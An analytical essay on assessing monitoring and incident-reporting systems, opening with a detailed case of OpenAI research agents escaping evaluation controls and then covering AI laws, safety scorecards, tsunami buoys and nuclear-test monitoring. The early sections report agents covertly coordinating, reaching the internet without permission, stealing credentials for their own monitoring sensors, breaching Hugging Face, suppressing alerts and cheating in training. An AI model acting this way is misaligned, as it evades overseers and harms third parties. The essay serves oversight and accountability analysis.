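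OpenAI and the state of California have each given a shorter account of these events. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and added that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily take that to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. California, which sued the company in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Both accounts differ somewhat from the August timeline, in which OpenAI's own tool alerted it to the agents and information from Hugging Face helped to show what else they had done.

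### Two failures with different remedies

The first failure was in coverage. OpenAI implies, but does not state, that the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. It writes that such monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, and it discusses what its present system would have done if it had been running. The March figure could therefore be accurate and still not apply to ExploitGym, because it left out the agents' whole category of work. For the same reason, their activity was not part of the declared gap of under 0.1%.

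The second failure was in escalation. OpenAI's network tools covered the research environment, and on 27 June they flagged the scan. People investigated promptly and got the facts right, but they judged that the run could continue, and what they knew about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. Part of the reason may be that ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so signs of an attack can look like the test going to plan.

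Wider monitoring would fix only the first failure. The staff on call in June already knew that agents were communicating where they shouldn't and moving through the network. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have shown them why, which might have changed their minds, but the same people would still have made the decision under the same rule.

Outside reporters emphasise different failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses more on the signs that staff saw and did not act on. Each is right about the failure it describes. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is writing rules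 on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

Stopping the agents also took time after the decision to do so. On 19 July, responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity tool that had raised the alert.

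### Whether the present monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. In the August report, it claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

OpenAI supports this counterfactual claim with that one sentence, which does not specify what activity the monitor would have flagged, when it would have flagged it, or which version of the monitor would have done so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did not check the claim because safeguards were outside the scope of their work at OpenAI and they had not seen the company's report.

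The claim is also more modest than it sounds. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed data. A monitor that first flagged the agents two days later would still have paged someone more than a day before the breach. OpenAI may have worded the claim cautiously, or the monitor may have reacted to something later than the first internet access. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the time of the first flag.

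It's also easier to detect an incident after studying it. OpenAI writes that hindsight helped it improve its searches of old records for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If it made the same improvements to the live monitor, the monitor should pass a test on the Hugging Face records, but that would be little evidence that it can detect future incidents.

There is slightly more evidence for another safeguard, called auto-review. In this mode, which OpenAI offers its customers, a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. The company calls these experiments preliminary and does not say how many records it used. Because all the records came from the incident, the test cannot show how often auto-review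 would interrupt harmless work.

To check the claim about paging, an outsider would need the monitor exactly as it stood on a stated date, including the threshold at which it pages someone, and the agents' records from 7 July onwards, with a time for each action. They could then run the records through the monitor in order and note when it first paged someone. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions, so the three had to estimate them.

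The same outsider should also run the monitor on ordinary research records from those weeks and count how often it would have paged the security team. A monitor that would have paged them on 9 July is much less impressive if it would also have paged them 40 times on 8 July. OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the main model involved, and it acknowledges that cheating is hard to distinguish from a clever shortcut. Incidents that weren't used to develop the monitor would test detection more fairly than this one.

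The claim also depends on the monitor staying on. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An outsider would therefore want to know whether an agent under test can access its monitor.

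### The 30-minute goal

OpenAI's August plan includes a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The 30 minutes start when the monitor raises a flag, not when the agent begins to misbehave. If the monitor takes six hours to flag misbehavior and the notification goes out 20 minutes later, OpenAI has met its goal even though staff were notified six hours and 20 minutes after the misbehavior began.

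A second limit of 30 minutes applies to the people who receive the most serious alerts. If they can't establish in that time that a flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. Its effect depends largely on what the company means by a false positive, however. A responder who believes that an agent is only doing what its test requires might honestly label a correct flag a false positive, as reviewers at Anthropic have done with flags on faulty training tasks.

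OpenAI has so far published a target but no record of how often it meets it. In the case it disclosed in September, a person saw the flag quickly, but stopping the run took much longer. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

To check the goal, an outsider would need a log of every serious alert showing when the agent first misbehaved, when the monitor flagged it, when a person began to review it and when the activity stopped. The slowest cases would be more informative than the average. Looking at nights and weekends separately would also help, because a team that responds in ten minutes on a Tuesday afternoon may be much slower at those times. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday and those of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, the 19 July one at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Nothing in the company's account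 suggests that the hour delayed anyone.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that the company's statements about robust monitoring misled customers and the public.

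The state is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

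According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI presents the incident as a "warning shot" for the world and attributes it to a rare and unexpected combination of events. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to the stronger safeguards OpenAI has added since July.

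OpenAI's own timeline lends considerable support to the state's case on the missed signs. It would have been hard to predict in April that agents would build a message board, but by 7 July, when the evaluations resumed, staff had seen agents use one, go online without permission and take over an internal system. Whether OpenAI misled anyone is harder to determine and depends on the wording of each assurance. Even if a statement that covers only coding agents is true, a court could find that an ordinary reader would have understood it to cover the riskiest tests as well.

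The lawsuit may also reveal evidence that OpenAI has not published. A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded that the company preserve all records of the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Replaying the July events through a newer monitor would require those records.

California also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. International Business Times UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. How OpenAI learned of each incident would be the most useful detail for judging its monitoring. If its monitors flagged 70 of the 80 at the time, they were working fairly well on the incidents that anyone has found. If staff discovered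 most of them months later in old records, or heard about them from the victims, the monitors were missing most of what they were supposed to catch.

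## Official announcements, self-assessments and scorecards

OpenAI published its timeline only after its agents had broken into another company. Outsiders usually have nothing so detailed and must judge a monitoring system by its announcement, the law behind it, the operator's own assessment, or a research institute's score. These documents can't show that a system would catch the next incident, but they can often show that nobody has built it yet or that it was never meant to catch the incidents people have in mind.

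### Traces that a real system leaves

A government system needs authority, money and people, so it leaves traces in public records. The main traces are a legal basis, a budget, named staff, a working channel for receiving reports, and published output such as alerts, statistics or accounts of particular incidents.

A law obliges someone to set up the monitoring system, and a budget and staff suggest that someone is doing so. An outsider can test an intake channel by sending a question through it. Published output is the best evidence of the five, because an office that issues a dated account of an incident must at least have learned of that incident.

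The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published the report a week later. The report covers only the institute's own tests, so it does not show whether the British government would hear of an incident at a company.

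A missing trace is weaker evidence than a present one, because security agencies keep some budgets and names secret and a new office may need a year before it has anything to publish. But if all five traces are still missing long after an announcement, the simplest explanation is that the system doesn't exist.

### The American centre and the clearinghouse

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in water, finance and other sectors already use such centers to warn each other about attacks. As Cybersecurity Dive described it, the plan only "recommends" that the Department of Homeland Security create the center, which is a weak legal basis.

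Seven months later, plans for the centre were still in draft. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told reporters on 3 February 2026 that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described the project as "a pre-decisional memo right now" with several options still open. One reason for the delay was concern about duplicating what companies already do. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology sector, had raised the same point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The government does not seem to have announced the launch of its centre since.

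In October 2025, EIN Presswire's press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the launch of a centre in Florida also called the AI-ISAC. This centre belongs to an association of information-sharing organisations and is not the one in the White House plan. An outsider who read only the headline would record the White House's centre as launched, although four months later the responsible official could not give a date for it.

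On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and on the 42nd day the White House announced one, called Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was "already operative". Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* traces its legal basis to section 2(d) of the order and notes that participation is voluntary. Its intake channel is VINCE, a platform where people who find software flaws can report them. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* gave 17 September as the launch date of a successor, which all reports to CISA must use after 17 November.

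The other evidence is weaker. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House declined to say which companies were taking part. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found that funding for the central technology was uncertain. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the group handling the reports had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also urged the Treasury to record a baseline at once, or "nobody will ever know if this helped". Any later figure for how long critical flaws stay open will be hard to interpret without one from before July 2026.

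Staffing is a concern at CISA too. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)* (2026), the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee said the agency had lost more than 1,000 people since early 2025. Thompson opposes the administration, but a headcount is easy to check. In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was also missing from public discussions of a new White House task force on AI and cybersecurity. The law that protects companies when they share information about threats depends on short-term extensions. Mondaq gave its expiry date as 30 September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Why Trusted Data-Sharing Is Top of Mind for FedCiv Leaders* (2026) reported that a senator was still blocking a long-term renewal in October.

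Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, many of which people now find with the help of AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a tool that validates these reports and removes duplicates. Even if well staffed, it would not serve as an AI incident system. The break-in at Hugging Face might have produced several entries, one for each flaw the agents exploited, but the design described there includes no way for the government to learn that a company had lost control of its agents.

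### California's portal

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

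The office also has named staff. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, has answered legislators' questions in public. According to a footnote in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works for the office.

The first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the underlying reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) adds that even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions.

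The system was first tested before it had produced a report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Snow said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law defines incidents narrowly. Roughly, an incident counts if unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Stolen credentials and hacked servers do not qualify on their own. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's agents either.

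The January report could therefore list no incidents after a year in which at least three companies disclosed them. That zero might mean that the portal works and nothing met the definition, or that companies ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible state assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know how many reports the office received, including those below the threshold, and how many serious incidents it first heard about from the press.

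OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover agents that hijack a website without reaching confidential information, as agents tied to OpenAI did to a German site in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. If lawmakers base the new definition on the Hugging Face incident, they may have to amend it again when a different kind of incident occurs.

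### Europe, China and models nobody has released

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the matter is resolved. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press and in research papers, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

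Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that probably none of this applies to a model that a company has never released. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says the main model in the break-in was an internal research model that it never put on the market.

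There are two possible replies. The weaker one is that the agents acted in the real world, and Article 2(8) also says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, however, so it fits an escape from the laboratory poorly. The better reply is that other models were presumably involved, because OpenAI called the research model the primary driver. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, the duty might apply through that model. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the question in the code or in guidance, and points out that air-accident investigators examine test flights as well as scheduled ones.

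The gap matters because companies run their most dangerous tests before release. An outsider who counts reports to the AI Office will learn little about that stage, even if companies report conscientiously on the products they sell.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Rules from 2023 already require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary, and inform the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these rules are not directly tied to catastrophic events and serve mainly to control information. China therefore has a legal basis for monitoring and a recipient for reports, but an early warning about a dangerous model might still not reach Beijing. As with the country's disease-reporting network, people may have reasons to keep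 quiet even when they have a duty to report.

### Health systems that grade themselves

Public health has more experience comparing governments' claims with what outsiders find. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require governments to be able to detect and report outbreaks. Each government scores its own capacities every year and sends the results to the World Health Organization. Since 2016, countries have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation. The country scores itself, then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week, reviews the evidence and agrees on final scores with its hosts.

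A health ministry may score itself too high to look capable to voters, or too low to support a request for foreign aid. A visit by outside assessors corrects some of this, though the country chooses whether to have one, knows when it will happen, and has a say in the result. A fair comparison between the assessors' scores and the country's own needs the same capacity in the same year. If a country received 3 out of 5 for surveillance from the assessors in 2017 and gave itself 4 in 2019, it may have been generous, or it may have improved its laboratories in between.

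The Global Health Security Index is a third kind of score. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit, whose researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The average score was 40 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th.

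Within a few months, COVID-19 had made the ranking look wrong. The United States and the United Kingdom recorded far more deaths per person in 2020 than New Zealand or Vietnam. The United States had scored 98 out of 100 for early detection and reporting, yet in February 2020 the test kits that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories had a faulty component, and most of those laboratories could not test for weeks. A researcher reading documents in 2019 could see that the country had excellent laboratories and a plan for using them, but could not have found the fault in the test kits because they did not exist yet.

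Haider and colleagues tested the scores more systematically in a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology & Infection*. They asked whether countries with higher scores had found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths per million people by 1 July 2020. The index and the external evaluations correlated closely with each other (0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Their correlations with deaths per million were 0.31 and 0.37, so higher-scoring countries had, if anything, slightly more recorded deaths. On their own, the two scores accounted for roughly 10% and 14% of the variation in deaths. The time to the first detected case depended mostly on how likely the virus was to arrive from China, and the scores explained very little beyond that.

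The two assessments measured much the same things, such as laws, laboratories, plans and trained staff, so they could have agreed on those while both left out whatever decided the outcome. Their close agreement (0.82) therefore doesn't show that each confirmed the other.

Still, the comparison does not prove that the scores are worthless. COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, and rich countries with high scores tend to have old populations. In the study by Haider and colleagues, the share of people over 65 predicted deaths much better than either score did. Recorded deaths also depend on the surveillance being assessed. If 1,000 people die of the disease in each of two countries, and one identifies 900 of those deaths and the other 300, the country with better surveillance appears to have had three times as many deaths.

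Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 by adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths, which count all deaths above the normal number whether or not a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. Countries with higher scores on the index then did have lower mortality, although the United States remained a striking exception. An earlier study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, also made adjustments but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better.

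The dispute is partly about what the index was for. Its defenders can fairly say that it measured the tools a country had, and that no index could foresee whether leaders would use them. But this means an outsider cannot use the index alone to judge whether detection works. The tools are only the announced part of the system, and the first months of 2020 tested how they were used. Mortality is also a poor test of detection alone, since a country can spot an outbreak on the first day and then handle it badly. The time a country took to detect its first case is a better measure, but still a rough one, because no one knows exactly when the first infected traveller arrived in each country.

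### Counting countries with early warnings

The UN also relies on countries' own declarations. In 2022 its secretary-general, António Guterres, launched Early Warnings for All, which aims to protect everyone with early-warning systems by the end of 2027. UNDRR and the World Meteorological Organization track progress by counting the countries that report having a multi-hazard system, which covers several kinds of danger. The count rose from 52 in 2015 to 108 in 2024, or about 55% of countries.

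Governments report this figure themselves, so it can rise because a country has built a system or because it has reported an existing one for the first time. Both changes are welcome, but only a new system gives people more protection from floods. If 30 of the 56 additional countries already had a system in 2015 but had not reported it, the true number would have risen from 82 to 108, an increase of about a third, while the published count more than doubled.

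A count of countries also gives Tuvalu the same weight as India and does not measure how many people in each country a warning can reach. Indonesia could truthfully have reported having a system in 2018, when none of its buoys worked. The count is most useful for identifying countries without a system. Governments have little reason to deny having one, so once the countries that didn't answer are set aside, those missing from the list are a reasonable first guess at where people have no warnings.

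### Scorecards of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes an index about twice a year that grades AI companies on their safety practices, including incident reporting. The late 2025 edition lists "No information found" under serious incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

That entry means only that the institute's researchers found no public document, so the companies may still have had a procedure. In its response to the institute's survey, OpenAI described formal response plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call, and said that within the past year it had used its ability to withdraw a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published detailed accounts of criminals and state-backed groups misusing their models. These accounts show that the companies caught some misuse, but not how much they missed.

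The entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, looks much better. It lists seven capabilities, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, at least one live emergency drill in the past year, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. All seven come from the company's survey response, and they may all be true. But someone who skims the indicator would see more incident response at Z.ai than at Anthropic, when the main difference is that Z.ai answered specific questions and Anthropic made fewer public statements on the subject. The index would be easier to use if it separated what the researchers verified from what companies told them.

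Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published, which are policies on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasons for the score on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

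They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 35%, but the ceiling is 70%. For the twelve companies, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to write them. The gap was widest in governance (who decides and who checks), where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

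These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that does careful work but writes little about it can therefore score low, while one with good drafters can score high. For example, when the researchers gave Anthropic's framework the top score in December 2025, the gap in its bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms was already months old, and a closer reading of the framework would not have revealed it.

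The law may make the scores even harder to interpret. SB 53 allows fines when a large developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A cautious lawyer will prefer "may consider pausing" to "will pause within 24 hours". The researchers found wording like the former in most frameworks and marked it down, reasonably, because nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something. But a company that loosens a firm promise to avoid a fine will lose points even if its practices stay the same.

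The scores are probably more informative when used to compare a company with its own past. Drafting style and openness tend to change slowly, so if a commitment to outside testing or a reporting deadline disappears between versions, someone decided to remove it. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation, and KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute had recently warned that many leading companies were quietly walking back theirs. Few readers would notice such a change from the current version alone, so saving a copy of each framework on the day it comes out makes it easier to hold the company to it.

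## Uptime records and announced tests

Operating records can show whether a monitor was switched on last month, which a published framework describing it may not. Logs for sensors, sirens and data links record when the equipment worked, when it failed and when someone repaired it. Operators also test whole systems on dates they announce in advance.

### Availability and the tsunami buoys

Engineers usually calculate availability from two averages, the time a device runs before it fails and the time it takes to get it running again:

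Availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

A river gauge that runs for 300 days between failures and takes 15 days to repair is available 300/315 of the time, or about 95%. If the spare part has to come from abroad and the repair takes 150 days, availability drops to 300/450, or 67%, although the gauge is just as reliable.

Slow repairs accounted for much of the downtime in the US tsunami-buoy network, which has had 39 stations since March 2008, according to NOAA's *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®) Description*. Civil Beat's *Are Budget Cuts Affecting Tsunami Warning System* (2013) counted 13 buoys on NOAA's public map that were sending no data, which put availability at 67%. NOAA scientists had told PEER that buoys that stopped sending data stayed out of service for more than six months on average. If both figures were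 typical, a buoy ran for about a year between failures, since 12/(12 + 6) is 0.67. Availability would have risen to 80% if repairs had taken three months or if buoys had run for two years between failures.

Mike Angove, the director of NOAA's tsunami programme, said that outages peak at the end of winter, when bad weather limits maintenance, and that he expected the spring and summer maintenance cruises to help. But the season can't explain all the outages. According to HeraldNet's *U.S. tsunami warning system unreliable, report finds*, the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, found that 30% or more of the buoys were out of service at any given time.

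A network average also doesn't show which buoys are down. In July 2011, two of the buoys most critical to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center were completely down, one in the Aleutian Islands and one between Japan and Hawaii (Civil Beat, *Broken Buoys Create Gaps in Hawaii Tsunami Warning System*, 2011). If the other 37 had all been working, the network average would still have been 95%.

The same is true of NOAA's weather buoys today, and outsiders can see it because the agency lists every station separately. In NOAA's *Station Status Report* (2026) for 2 to 9 November, 14 of 106 moored buoys (13%) sent nothing. Three of those were Great Lakes buoys that crews had brought in for the previous winter and apparently not put back. But in the Gulf of Mexico, then in the last month of hurricane season, four of 11 buoys were silent, including one that had not transmitted since September 2022.

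Most of the other buoys delivered about 90% of their data that week, and the report mentions a problem at a data provider on shore. Faults in shared equipment can do far more harm, because the number of working buoys hardly matters when the whole data system is down. For several days one March, a "facilities issue" took the tsunami-buoy data system offline, according to PEER's *Key tsunami warning system offline for days*.

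### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. The stations detect shocks in the ground (seismic), sound underwater (hydroacoustic), very low-frequency sound in the air (infrasound), and radioactive particles and gases (radionuclide). The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which is better evidence that it works than any uptime figure.

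According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, surveyors first examine the site, and a contractor then builds the station. The CTBTO certifies the station only after checking that the equipment, infrastructure and settings meet the organisation's specifications and that data reach Vienna promptly. A local institution runs the station under contract. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and another eight had all their equipment but no certificate yet, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

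A certificate shows that a station was good enough when it was checked. The CTBTO reviews the certificate if a later change significantly affects the station's performance or data. Equipment also wears out, and in 2025 the organisation made 18 urgent purchases for stations that could no longer do their job or were at risk of becoming unable to. Host countries have to pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which many developing countries struggle to do. The European Union and several governments help them pay. Two auxiliary stations in Indonesia resumed operation in 2025.

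The CTBTO measures data availability, the share of time that its stations deliver data. Since 2013 the calculation has excluded seismic and acoustic data if the sensor gave no input or the signal never changed (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015, *Operation of International Monitoring System Network*). Without this exclusion, a broken seismometer that sent a flat line all year could score 100%. Radionuclide data count only once analysts in Vienna have reviewed and categorised them.

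The requirement is 98% for most stations and 95% for radionuclide stations. Nikolova and colleagues give the results for 2014, and CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives those for certified stations in 2024:

| Type of station | Required | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
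| Infrasound | 98% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 95% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Radionuclide, gases | 95% | 75.1% | 87.3% |

The 2025 document describes these levels as high without listing the requirement beside them. Only the particle stations met the requirement on average. They and the gas systems had improved greatly in ten years, but the figure for the primary seismic stations, which matter most for detecting an underground test, had fallen by almost eight percentage points. The hydroacoustic figure is an average over 11 stations, so one failed station could lower it by nine points and leave a large part of an ocean unmonitored.

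The communications network that carries the data has its own availability target of 99.5%. In 2025 it achieved 96.6%, or about 12 days of outage. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and calculates an "adjusted" figure of 99.60% without those sites. The adjustment is fair to the contractor that runs the network, which can't prevent a power cut at a remote station, but judging whether data from a nuclear test would have reached Vienna requires the unadjusted figure.

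### The Russian stations that fell silent

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian weapons test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Outside experts believe an experimental nuclear-powered missile blew up. Within days, five of the seven Russian radionuclide stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data to Vienna.

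Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, made the first gaps public and posted a simulation of where the wind would have carried radioactive particles. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* reports that, according to the simulation, the cloud would have reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo, in Siberia, on 13 August. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the two stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, went offline two days after the explosion, just before particles were likely to arrive. Zalesovo and Bilibino, in the far east, went offline on 13 August.

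Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that sending the data was entirely voluntary. He had a legal point, since the treaty is not in force, but he would not have needed to make it if the network had failed. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that the defence ministry both ran the stations and conducted the missile test.

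According to Pollack (2019), the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to have failed by chance. As a rough estimate, if each of seven stations is silent 5% of the time, as particle stations were on average in 2024, and they fail independently, the probability that at least five are silent on the same day is about 1 in 166,000. If each is silent 17% of the time, as in 2014, the probability is about 1 in 450. The estimate depends heavily on how often stations normally fail, which is a good reason for operators to publish each station's record.

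Both calculations assume that the stations failed independently, which would be wrong if a shared network had a fault. The dates are better evidence against an innocent fault. Three stations stopped transmitting on or just before the day the cloud was due, while the two that kept transmitting were in places it was not expected to reach. The timing fits less well for Bilibino, which the cloud might have reached days later or not at all, and for Peleduy, the fifth station. These two came back by 19 August and began to send the missing data, so their instruments had kept recording while nothing reached Vienna. That fits either a network fault or a decision to withhold the data.

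Each station adds a digital signature to its data and has devices that reveal tampering with its equipment enclosures. These measures make it hard to alter a reading secretly, but the operator can still stop sending data. Outsiders noticed when five stations did so only because the stations normally send data all the time. If the stations had reported only when they found something suspicious, outsiders could not have told whether those five had stopped working or had nothing to report.

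The silence also hid little. Later that month, Russia's weather service published a list of radioactive substances detected in Severodvinsk. These showed that the accident had involved nuclear fission, but they were not enough to reveal the engine's design, which several experts suspect was the real secret.

### Air-quality monitors that missed bad days

Nyonoksa was a single event, so a sceptic could still dismiss the gap as a coincidence. With hundreds of gaps, a researcher can test whether they fall on bad days more often than expected by chance. Mu, Rubin and Zou did this for US air-pollution monitors in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), whose final version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026.

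The study begins with a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. Three days before the lanes closed, the monitor stopped recording for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction. Anyone who switched the monitor off to hide the fumes would have had to know of the plan in advance.

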